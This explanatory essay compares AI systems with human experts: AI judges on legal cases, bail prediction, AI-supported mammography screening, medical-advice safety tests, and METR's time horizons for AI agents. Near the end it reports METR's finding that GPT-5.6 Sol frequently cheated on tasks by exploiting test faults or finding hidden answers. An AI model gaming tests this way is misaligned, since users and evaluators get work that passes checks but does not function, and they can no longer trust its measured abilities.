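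Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. According to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary, which the language model Claude drafted, suggested that a judge that behaved this way could be valuable where emotion might cloud a person's judgement, but Posner and Saran added in brackets that they doubted there were many such cases.

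GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges, but Posner and Saran do not conclude that it was the better judge. They argue that it decided like the students, whom few people would want as judges. This is weak evidence, because students can be worse judges overall and still handle precedent correctly. Posner and Saran also argue, in a passage quoted in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because they can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. Judges need this ability, but the experiment does not show them using it well, since they were swayed by a feature that the designers had chosen for its irrelevance.

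Norton, a bankruptcy judge, says she deals with bad rules differently. If the law compels her to set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, and may urge the higher court to reconsider. She also warns lawyers early that they may regret the ruling they are asking for, and suggests that they settle. On Posner and Saran's test she might look as formalist as GPT-4o, although she exercises much of her judgement in ways the test does not record.

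The experiment may make the judges look more lawless than they are, for two reasons. The designers deliberately used a weak precedent, and giving a weak precedent little weight can be good legal reasoning. The comparison also included only 31 judges, 15 or 16 on each side. With groups that small, the margin of error can reach about 35 percentage points, so the precedent could have swayed several judges without a detectable effect.

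### Whose law applies to a car accident

Posner and Saran's second experiment used a duller case with a clearer answer, taken from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022). That study gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a claim after a car accident. The accident happened in one state and the people involved lived in another. The judges had to decide which state's law applied, which mattered because one state capped the damages. Some had to apply a rule that the law of the place of the accident governs, and others a standard that favors the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

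They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, and no evidence that sympathy did. So the first experiment does not establish that sympathy generally sways judges. Spamann and Klerman (2023) add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the older rule instead. According to an early draft by Klerman and Spamann, many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap.

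In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5. According to press accounts, the model reached the legally correct outcome 100% of the time and the judges 52%. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School article on Posner's April 2026 lecture, reports that the models applied the rules with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent outcomes and made occasional errors of fact or law. The article does not give the percentages.

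A score of 52% could mean that the judges were guessing, but it could also mean that they understood the law and chose not to apply the cap, perhaps because it seemed unjust to the injured person. If the law required the cap in half of the versions, a judge who always awarded full compensation would score 50%, about the same as one who guessed.

*Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, as the original study did, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a standard may be using the discretion it gives. The rule leaves much less room for discretion, and the judges made errors in applying it too. The model was clearly better than the judges at the narrow task of applying a known rule to given facts. However, descriptions of the original study had been public since 2021 and may have been in GPT-5's training data.

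### Law or justice, but not both

A model could perhaps be instructed to consider more than the rules. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale, in six experiments with short invented cases and about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2024 or 2025, with laypeople and legal professionals, some of them judges.

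When the researchers told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. People balanced law and justice. Asking the models for reasons or showing them precedents had little effect. Telling them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less formalist. This shift was slightly larger than the one Posner and Saran had achieved, but the models remained far more rigid than people.

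If a court delegated cases to one of these models, the model would decide the result, but the hardest part of the judgement would fall to the administrator who writes its instruction. Suppose a tenant pays her rent a day late because she was in hospital, and the lease allows eviction. A human judge would weigh the lease against the hardship. With the model, an administrator who never sees the tenant has in effect settled the case by choosing "law" or "justice" before anyone knows about the hospital.

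Katz and Zamir also found that the models' decisions varied far less than people's. This is usually good, since whether a tenant keeps her home should not depend on which judge hears the case. But disagreement between judges also helps an appeal court see where the law is unclear. If 40 of 100 judges would evict her and 60 would not, there will soon be conflicting rulings. A model that evicts every tenant in her position produces no such conflict, so its rulings look like settled law even when all of them are wrong.

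The models are less consistent when the wording of a question changes. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on how an ordinary speaker would understand legal texts. Their answers changed with the format of the question and diverged from human judgements. American judges have already tried models for this purpose. One federal appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in his opinion, although the answer did not decide the case. A model may give the same answer every time to one version of such a question and a different answer to another version, so repeating the first version would not reveal the problem.

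### The order of the evidence

Hardly anyone thinks that a verdict should depend on which side's evidence the judge reads last. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects judgments of guilt, using six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came first. The models and the human participants rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. Some gave only a final rating, and others also gave one after the first part.

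The human ratings came from an earlier experiment with 120 participants, who were judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople. Each model produced 720 final ratings. These are the averages:

| Who rated, and how | Exonerating part last | Incriminating part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, final rating only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with interim rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
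| GPT-4o, final rating only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with interim rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, final rating only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with interim rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and models both rated the defendant as more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part came last. The effect was at least as large in GPT-4o as in people, and much smaller in GPT-5.2. Giving an interim rating also made GPT-4o harsher in both orders, which did not happen with people. The researchers also told the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be ready to justify their rating. In GPT-4o, the instruction to reason carefully shrank the effect by about 0.3 points, and the other two made no reliable difference.

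The newer model does better than people on this criterion, and we can judge that without a theory of law. An interim rating still more than doubles its order effect, which matters if a court uses a model to screen cases first and assess them fully later. The test also measures only one kind of mistake, so a useless program that rated every defendant 5 would show no order effect.

### What to count as a correct decision

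Showing that a machine is more accurate than a judge requires correct answers to compare both with. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) starts with baseball, where such answers seem to exist. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and even opponents of automated umpires admit that the machines are more accurate. Yet umpires do not apply the written rule literally. A pitch that barely clips the bottom edge of the strike zone is arguably a strike under the rule, but umpires usually call it a ball, and players and fans expect them to. Baseball therefore has a small version of the dispute about GPT-4o, even though Moor would have said that calling balls and strikes has clear standards.

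Courts have no independent measure of the correct sentence, so researchers use other judges as the benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares criminal sentences from several models with the average sentence that judges gave. Every model was closer to this average than the judges themselves were. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that the models must then be closer to any plausible one. That does not follow. Suppose three judges give 2, 4 and 6 years, and a model gives 3.5. The model is half a year from the average, while the judges are 1.3 years from it on average. But if the correct sentence is 6 years, the model is wrong by 2.5 years and the judges by 2 on average. Closeness to the average shows that a model avoids unusual sentences, but not whether it repeats a mistake that most judges make.

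Hasday proposes comparing machines and lower-court judges by how well their decisions match those of judges on appeal. The legal system already accepts this standard, but the scores need careful interpretation. If an appeal court overturned 70 of 100 rulings, a program that always predicted "overturned" would be right 70% of the time without reading the cases. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case in the Supreme Court's term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance.

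Hasday observes that civil procedure normally puts accuracy first and gives it up only when a slight gain would be disproportionately expensive. In debates about robot judges, people tend to ask instead whether the machine is accurate enough that a human judge is not worth paying for. Arbitration is likely to test this early, because providers such as the American Arbitration Association promise much cheaper and faster decisions through their platforms. A business that agrees to use such a platform can accept a lower threshold of accuracy for itself, but a criminal defendant has made no such agreement.

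### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail cases seem to offer a better benchmark than other judges' opinions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant will do if released. The court later learns whether a released defendant came back to court and whether the police arrested him again.

The best-known study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), predates the language models discussed above. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on records from New York City to predict which defendants were risky. Hasday quotes their two main results. The program could reduce crime by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or reduce jailing by 18.5% to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both results come from the same predictions and differ only in how many defendants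 the program would jail.

Suppose the judges in a city jail 1,000 people, and those they release commit 1,000 crimes. At the top of the ranges, the city could prevent 247 crimes or keep 419 people out of jail. These options are equally good if preventing one crime is worth as much as avoiding about 1.7 jailings (419/247). Anyone who values preventing a crime more than that should choose less crime over less jailing, and vice versa. At the bottom of the ranges, the break-even figure is about 1.3. More records could narrow these ranges, but the city would still have to decide how to weigh a burglary against three months in jail for a man who has not been convicted. The choice also affects who benefits, since jailing fewer people helps defendants, while preventing crime mostly helps possible victims.

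Court records contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges chose to release, so nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. A jailed defendant may be more dangerous than a released one with the same age, charge and criminal record, because the judge may have jailed him for something that isn't in the data, such as threatening a witness in the corridor. If researchers assume the two would have behaved alike, a program that would release the jailed defendant can look safer than it is.

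Kleinberg and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants. In a simplified version, a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of another 100. The researchers let the program choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. All 160 were in fact released, so the researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. If fewer of the program's 80 commit crimes, the program chose the extra 10 to jail better than the strict judge did.

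The method works only among people whom the lenient judge released, so it cannot show what would happen if the program released some of the 10 whom even that judge had jailed. The researchers had to make assumptions about those people, which is one reason they gave ranges. So the evidence is strongest for a program that is stricter than the most lenient judges, and weaker for one that would release more people than any judge has. Hasday, too, thinks this kind of comparison is difficult in any area of law, including bail.

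### Scores in a working court

In a simulated case, the researchers see every decision and can change one fact and nothing else. But they have done part of the judge's work by settling the facts and choosing what goes into the file. No witness lies, and no lawyer adapts to the machine. Posner notes in his lecture that judges work within a hierarchy of courts and under political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce. Court records reflect all of this, but they don't show what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

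In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) evaluated a trial in a real court that randomly determined whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score before deciding on cash bail. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash from people who would otherwise have missed court or offended, and did not require it from the rest. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Letting the score or a language model decide alone would have made them worse.

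This result does not refute the New York study, which used a different program and compared it with different judges. But it does show that a program can predict well without improving a judge's decisions, since the judge may ignore the score or already know what it adds. The analysis of the trial also treats both jailing or charging a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one as mistakes, and the comparison can change if one mistake counts for more than the other. The judge in the trial received the score only as advice and kept the authority to decide, so the result for the score alone is a calculation about a form of delegation the court never tried.

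## Trials and tests in medicine

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about patients with those of simple statistical formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks over the information informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the information into a prediction. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of health and behaviour and found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two were closer or the clinician did better.

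In these comparisons, "better" meant more accurate at predicting, despite the word "efficiency" in the 1996 title. Accuracy doesn't measure the cost of each method or the severity of its mistakes. If a formula and a psychiatrist each misjudge 10 patients in 100, they get the same score, even if the formula's mistakes lead to needless nights on a ward and the psychiatrist's lead to suicides. The comparisons also tested only how to combine information, some of which, such as interviewers' ratings, came from people. A hospital that dismissed its interviewers would therefore have had less information to put into the formula.

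### Sweden's trial of breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) measured efficiency and safety separately, which makes it a good model for other comparisons. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening programmes in Europe normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Because the assignment was random, any large difference between the groups' results probably came from the method of reading.

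In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial delegated only the decision about whether a mammogram needed a second reader, and a radiologist still looked at every image. AJMC (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the results might justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists, who could then do other clinical work.

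*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%. These figures are consistent, since a thousand mammograms need 2,000 readings if two radiologists read each one, but only 1,100 if 900 of them get a single reading, a cut of 45%. The fall in workload is a measure of efficiency, but it leaves out the price of the software.

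To measure safety, the researchers counted the cancers that screening found and the interval cancers, which are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. The table also gives sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, and the other figures come from Gommers and colleagues.

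| Measure | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers checked whether the software was safe to keep using before they had the results on interval cancers. Their interim safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), covered the first 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The difference just missed statistical significance, so the analysis was evidence only that detection had not fallen.

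AusDoc's headline overstates the final results. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The trial supports the weaker claim that the AI-supported method was not much worse.

### Who decides what "not much worse" means

The trial tested this weaker claim with a non-inferiority limit, the largest increase in harm that researchers will accept from a new method. MASAI set the limit at a 20% increase in interval cancers, and the AI-supported method would pass only if the whole confidence interval lay below it. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18%, so the method passed. With a limit of 15%, it would have failed on the same results.

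Researchers normally set the limit in the trial's protocol, before they see any results, and an ethics committee or a regulator may object to it. They can't derive the number from statistics. At the rate in the comparison group, a 20% increase would mean about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Anyone who accepts this limit is willing to risk that many late diagnoses for the method's other benefits, chiefly the time it saves radiologists. The limit is the kind of safety threshold the benefits office could use, and someone has to justify it in the same way.

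Practical reasons also favor a higher limit. If the two methods were equally good, a trial with a limit of 10% would need nearly four times as many women as one with a limit of 20%. This is a good reason to accept some uncertainty, but it is unrelated to how bad a late diagnosis is.

Using such limits repeatedly could be a problem for software that companies update often. Suppose a hospital tests each new version only against the previous one, again with a limit of 20%. In the worst case, four successive versions could each pass and together double the number of interval cancers, since 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep comparing new versions with the original double reading.

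### Finding more cancers

The increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, looks like direct evidence that the AI-supported method was safer, and it was statistically significant. But screening can raise its sensitivity by finding more cancers as well as by leaving fewer to appear later. For the AI group, the sensitivity is

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%.

If the AI group's interval cancer rate had been 1.76, the same as the other group's, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the increase came from the extra cancers found at screening.

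Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the most favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have appeared within the two years. Many would probably have been found at a later screening, and finding them sooner may help the patient. Others might never have caused illness. Finding these is called overdiagnosis, and it harms women through unnecessary treatment.

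The European panel thinks the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found fewer large interval cancers in the AI group (38 against 48) and fewer invasive ones (75 against 89). These results are encouraging, but a tumour's size at detection doesn't show how fast it would have grown. The trial also did not compare deaths from breast cancer, which screening is meant to prevent.

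### Harm in written medical advice

The software in MASAI gave each mammogram a score, whereas a doctor who asks a language model how to treat a patient may receive a dozen recommendations, each of which can help or harm. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test of such recommendations in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 cases in ten specialties from written questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and altered details to protect the patients' identities. They listed 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a blood test or starting an antibiotic.

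Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action on a nine-point scale. They judged whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm and how severe the harm of a wrong decision would be. A potential harm counted as severe only if all three agreed. A model makes an error of commission when it recommends an inappropriate action, and an error of omission when it leaves out an appropriate one.

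In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer wanted to continue treatment after reacting dangerously to an infusion of a cancer drug. GPT-5.5 advised the doctor to cancel the next dose and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction. The study presents Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

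The first version of the study tested 31 models. The worst made at least one severe error in 22% of cases, and the best in about 9%. A 2026 revision added newer models, and the rates ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. These errors could harm a patient only if a doctor treated the advice as complete and followed it.

The researchers also scored an imaginary adviser that never recommended anything. In the revised version, it made severe errors in 37% of cases, more than any of the models, but no errors of commission. It would be the safest of all if "do no harm" meant only that an adviser should never recommend anything harmful. We should count omissions as harm too, since a patient whose doctor never orders the test for her infection can die of it.

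In the first version, omissions made up 76.6% of the severe errors, compared with 63.9% for a program that picked actions at random. Part of this may come from the grading, because another language model marked the answers and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many of the missing actions were advice to patients or follow-up visits, which a doctor might arrange without being told. But a model can also avoid bad recommendations by making few recommendations of any kind. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest for restraint, which measures how well a model avoids recommendations of doubtful value. It also scored lowest for completeness, and included every important action in only 28% of cases.

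Ten physicians then worked on 30 of the cases with search engines and reference works but no AI. On the study's safety score, which weighs errors by their severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. The physicians were generalists answering questions that other generalists had found hard enough to send to a specialist, so the study doesn't show that any model gives safer advice than the specialist who would normally reply.

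Ordinary tests predicted these safety scores poorly. The safety scores had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions and 0.64 with ratings from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Even the higher correlation leaves about 60% of the variation in safety unexplained. Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, showed no significant correlation with safety. This may be partly because most recent models do so well on such questions that their scores hardly differ, in which case a hospital can't use those scores to choose the safer model.

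The revised version combines the errors into a single score, in which a moderate harm counts as much as 8 mild ones and a severe harm as much as 24. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small changes to them hardly affected the models' ranking. This stability makes the ranking more reliable, but it is no reason to think that 24 rashes are as bad as one stroke. A patient or a hospital could reasonably prefer other weights.

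### Doctor and machine together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested whether people working with AI do better than either alone, as many expect of a doctor with a good program. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, though most of the tasks had nothing to do with medicine. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

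The result depended on which of them was stronger. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. The paper gives an example from one set of experiments, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
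| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the AI. If so, giving a doctor the final say as a safeguard may lower accuracy on the tasks where the machine is better. It may still be safer if the doctor adds a few minor mistakes but prevents a fatal one.

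These experiments predate most of the models that doctors use today. The revised version of the NOHARM study includes a randomised experiment from April 2026 with 101 practising physicians. Each wrote treatment plans for six cases, two with ordinary references, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked. Access to AI improved the plans significantly, but they still scored lower than those the best models produced alone. The older experiments showed the same pattern where the AI did better than the person.

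Many of the physicians hardly used the assistant. Those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out good suggestions it had made. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's. So the physicians knew useful things the model had missed. However, the scoring probably favours the model, because it rewards long, complete lists, and a busy doctor may not write down what seems obvious.

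People may need practice to learn when a machine is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. In those experiments, the person and AI together tended to do slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, and in the others slightly worse, though neither result clearly differed from zero. The AI's explanations were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. None of the studies had assigned feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

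If feedback does matter, some parts of medicine will have trouble providing it. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years that she missed a cancer, and by then she will have read thousands of others. Hospitals could shorten the wait by mixing in old mammograms whose outcomes they already know.

Mistakes can also pass from the doctor to the machine. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave 21 models a clinician's reasoning that included harmful advice. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the recommendations that could have killed the patient, and more than half of those that would have done mild or moderate harm. Asking each model the same question several times, and keeping only what most of its answers contained, cut the first figure to 5.3%. But this filter also removed about a fifth of the experts' helpful recommendations,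 so whether it makes the advice safer depends on how harmful those omissions are. A doctor who asks a model for a second opinion would probably do better not to include her own opinion in the question.

A short experiment can't show what happens to a doctor's skill after years of relying on a machine. MASAI tested how well radiologists read mammograms with the software, but not whether they could still read them as well without it. To find out, researchers could randomly assign radiologists to work with or without AI for several years, then test all of them without it. A loss of skill would do little harm while the software worked, but it would matter a great deal if the software failed. It would also weaken the oversight that Kuflik thinks people must keep.

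### Choosing what to compare

Swedish hospitals had two radiologists read each mammogram and wanted to know what would happen if software replaced the second one in most cases. Comparing the software alone with a radiologist alone would not have told them, because they neither worked that way nor planned to. The outcome depends partly on how often the radiologist and the software miss the same cancers, just as the outcome in the benefits office depended on the clerk catching the machine's errors.

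The effect of the same software also depends on where it enters the process. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that any mammogram the software scored above a set level then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This doesn't reduce the number of first readings, but it adds a third chance to detect each cancer. A hospital might prefer this arrangement if it is worried about missed cancers, or the one in MASAI if it is short of radiologists.

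Sometimes the realistic alternative to a model is no expert. Wu and colleagues point out that specialists are hard to reach in many areas, and that waiting for one also does harm. A patient who would otherwise wait three months for an appointment may be better off with a model, even if its advice is worse than the specialist's.

Testing the machine alone is still worthwhile. In the hotel-review experiment, a researcher who compared only people with and without AI would have seen accuracy rise from 55% to 69% and recommended the combination. Only the result for the AI alone shows that it was more accurate without the people.

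### Extra false alarms and earlier diagnoses

A randomised trial can measure the effect of using a particular program in a particular way, with the patients and doctors in the trial. This is much stronger evidence than comparing a hospital before and after it bought the software, because other things may have changed in the meantime. But the result may not apply to another program or another way of using the same one, as *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* warns. A trial also provides little evidence about rare common-cause failures, such as a faulty update that gives every mammogram a low score, so that each is read by only one reader.

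A trial also cannot determine how much one kind of harm matters compared with another. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a false alarm can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary invasive procedures. In MASAI, the two groups had the same rate of false alarms, about 15 per 1,000 women, so nobody had to weigh more false alarms against earlier diagnosis. Other programmes will have to weigh them whenever they choose how suspicious a mammogram must look before they call a woman back.

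Suppose a programme lowers this level in two steps. For every 10,000 women, the first step finds 5 more cancers and causes 50 more false alarms, and the second finds 1 more cancer and causes 100 more false alarms. There are 10 extra false alarms for each earlier diagnosis at the first step and 100 at the second. The average over both steps is 25, which might seem acceptable to someone who would refuse the second step alone. If half of the extra cancers would never have made anyone ill, the number of false alarms for each useful diagnosis doubles.

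A good trial could measure all of these numbers except, perhaps, the amount of overdiagnosis, which takes many years to estimate. The programme would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each earlier diagnosis. A woman whose sister died of breast cancer might accept a hundred, while another who has already had two needless biopsies might not accept ten. Since the software already gives every mammogram a score, the programme could let each woman choose the score at which she is called back.

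## Speed, reliability and overstepping in work done by AI agents

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In the medical studies, the models gave advice that a doctor could ignore. An agent asked to repair a booking website edits the code itself, so it has made many small decisions before anyone sees the result.

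### Half the time, or four times in five

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. Agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's success rate from the time people needed. If h is the human time at which the curve passes 50%, then for a task that takes people t minutes

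success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, and not how long the agent works. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. Two points fix the curve, so one can calculate what it implies at stricter levels:

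| Required success rate | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 27 min |
| 90% (calculated) | 9 min | 7 min |
| 99% (calculated) | 29 seconds | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 would seem twice as good as GPT-5 to someone who needs an agent to succeed 50% of the time, almost the same to someone who needs 80%, and worse to someone who needs 90%.

The last two rows are not measurements. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models. So small differences in that range, including the one between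 25 and 27 minutes, mean very little, and going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

The success rate an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a task takes a person T minutes, checking the agent's work takes c minutes, and the person redoes the task whenever the agent fails. If the agent's success rate is p, delegation takes an average of c + (1 − p)T minutes of the person's time, so it saves time when c < pT. For a four-hour task and a 50% success rate, checking must take less than two hours. An agent that fails half the time can therefore still be efficient, but only if somebody checks its work and can recognise a failure.

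How failures are spread across tasks also matters. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would not help with the tasks it always failed. A user who could recognise in advance the tasks it always completed could delegate them with little risk, even though its average success rate is poor.

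METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take skilled professionals who don't know the project. They have about five years of experience on average, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who had maintained the booking website for years would finish sooner. METR also averages only the times of successful attempts, so the time horizon doesn't show how often people fail at the same tasks, and a 50% success rate may be better or worse than a person's.

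### One model with three scores

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids, for instance by finding the hidden answer. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, Sol's 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours. The estimate rises to 71 hours if those attempts are left out, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and to over 270 hours if they count as successes.

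Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* says the first figure puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the last would put it far above both. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks as unreliable.

Counting cheating as failure seems right for someone deciding whether to delegate, because a booking website that passes its test but can't take bookings is no use to its owner. But a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so 11.3 hours may understate what Sol can do while describing fairly well what a user would get from it. METR also thinks the amount of cheating depends partly on how the instructions are worded, so a user who spelled out what was forbidden might get better work from the same model.

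### Away from the test suite

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of it. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that models were still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers can train a model by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, so agents tend to be strongest where Moor would say the standards are clear.

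Test tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeed at its own researchers' tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By type of work, it ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Some of the improvement may come from the choice of tasks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they gave the agents as the models improved.

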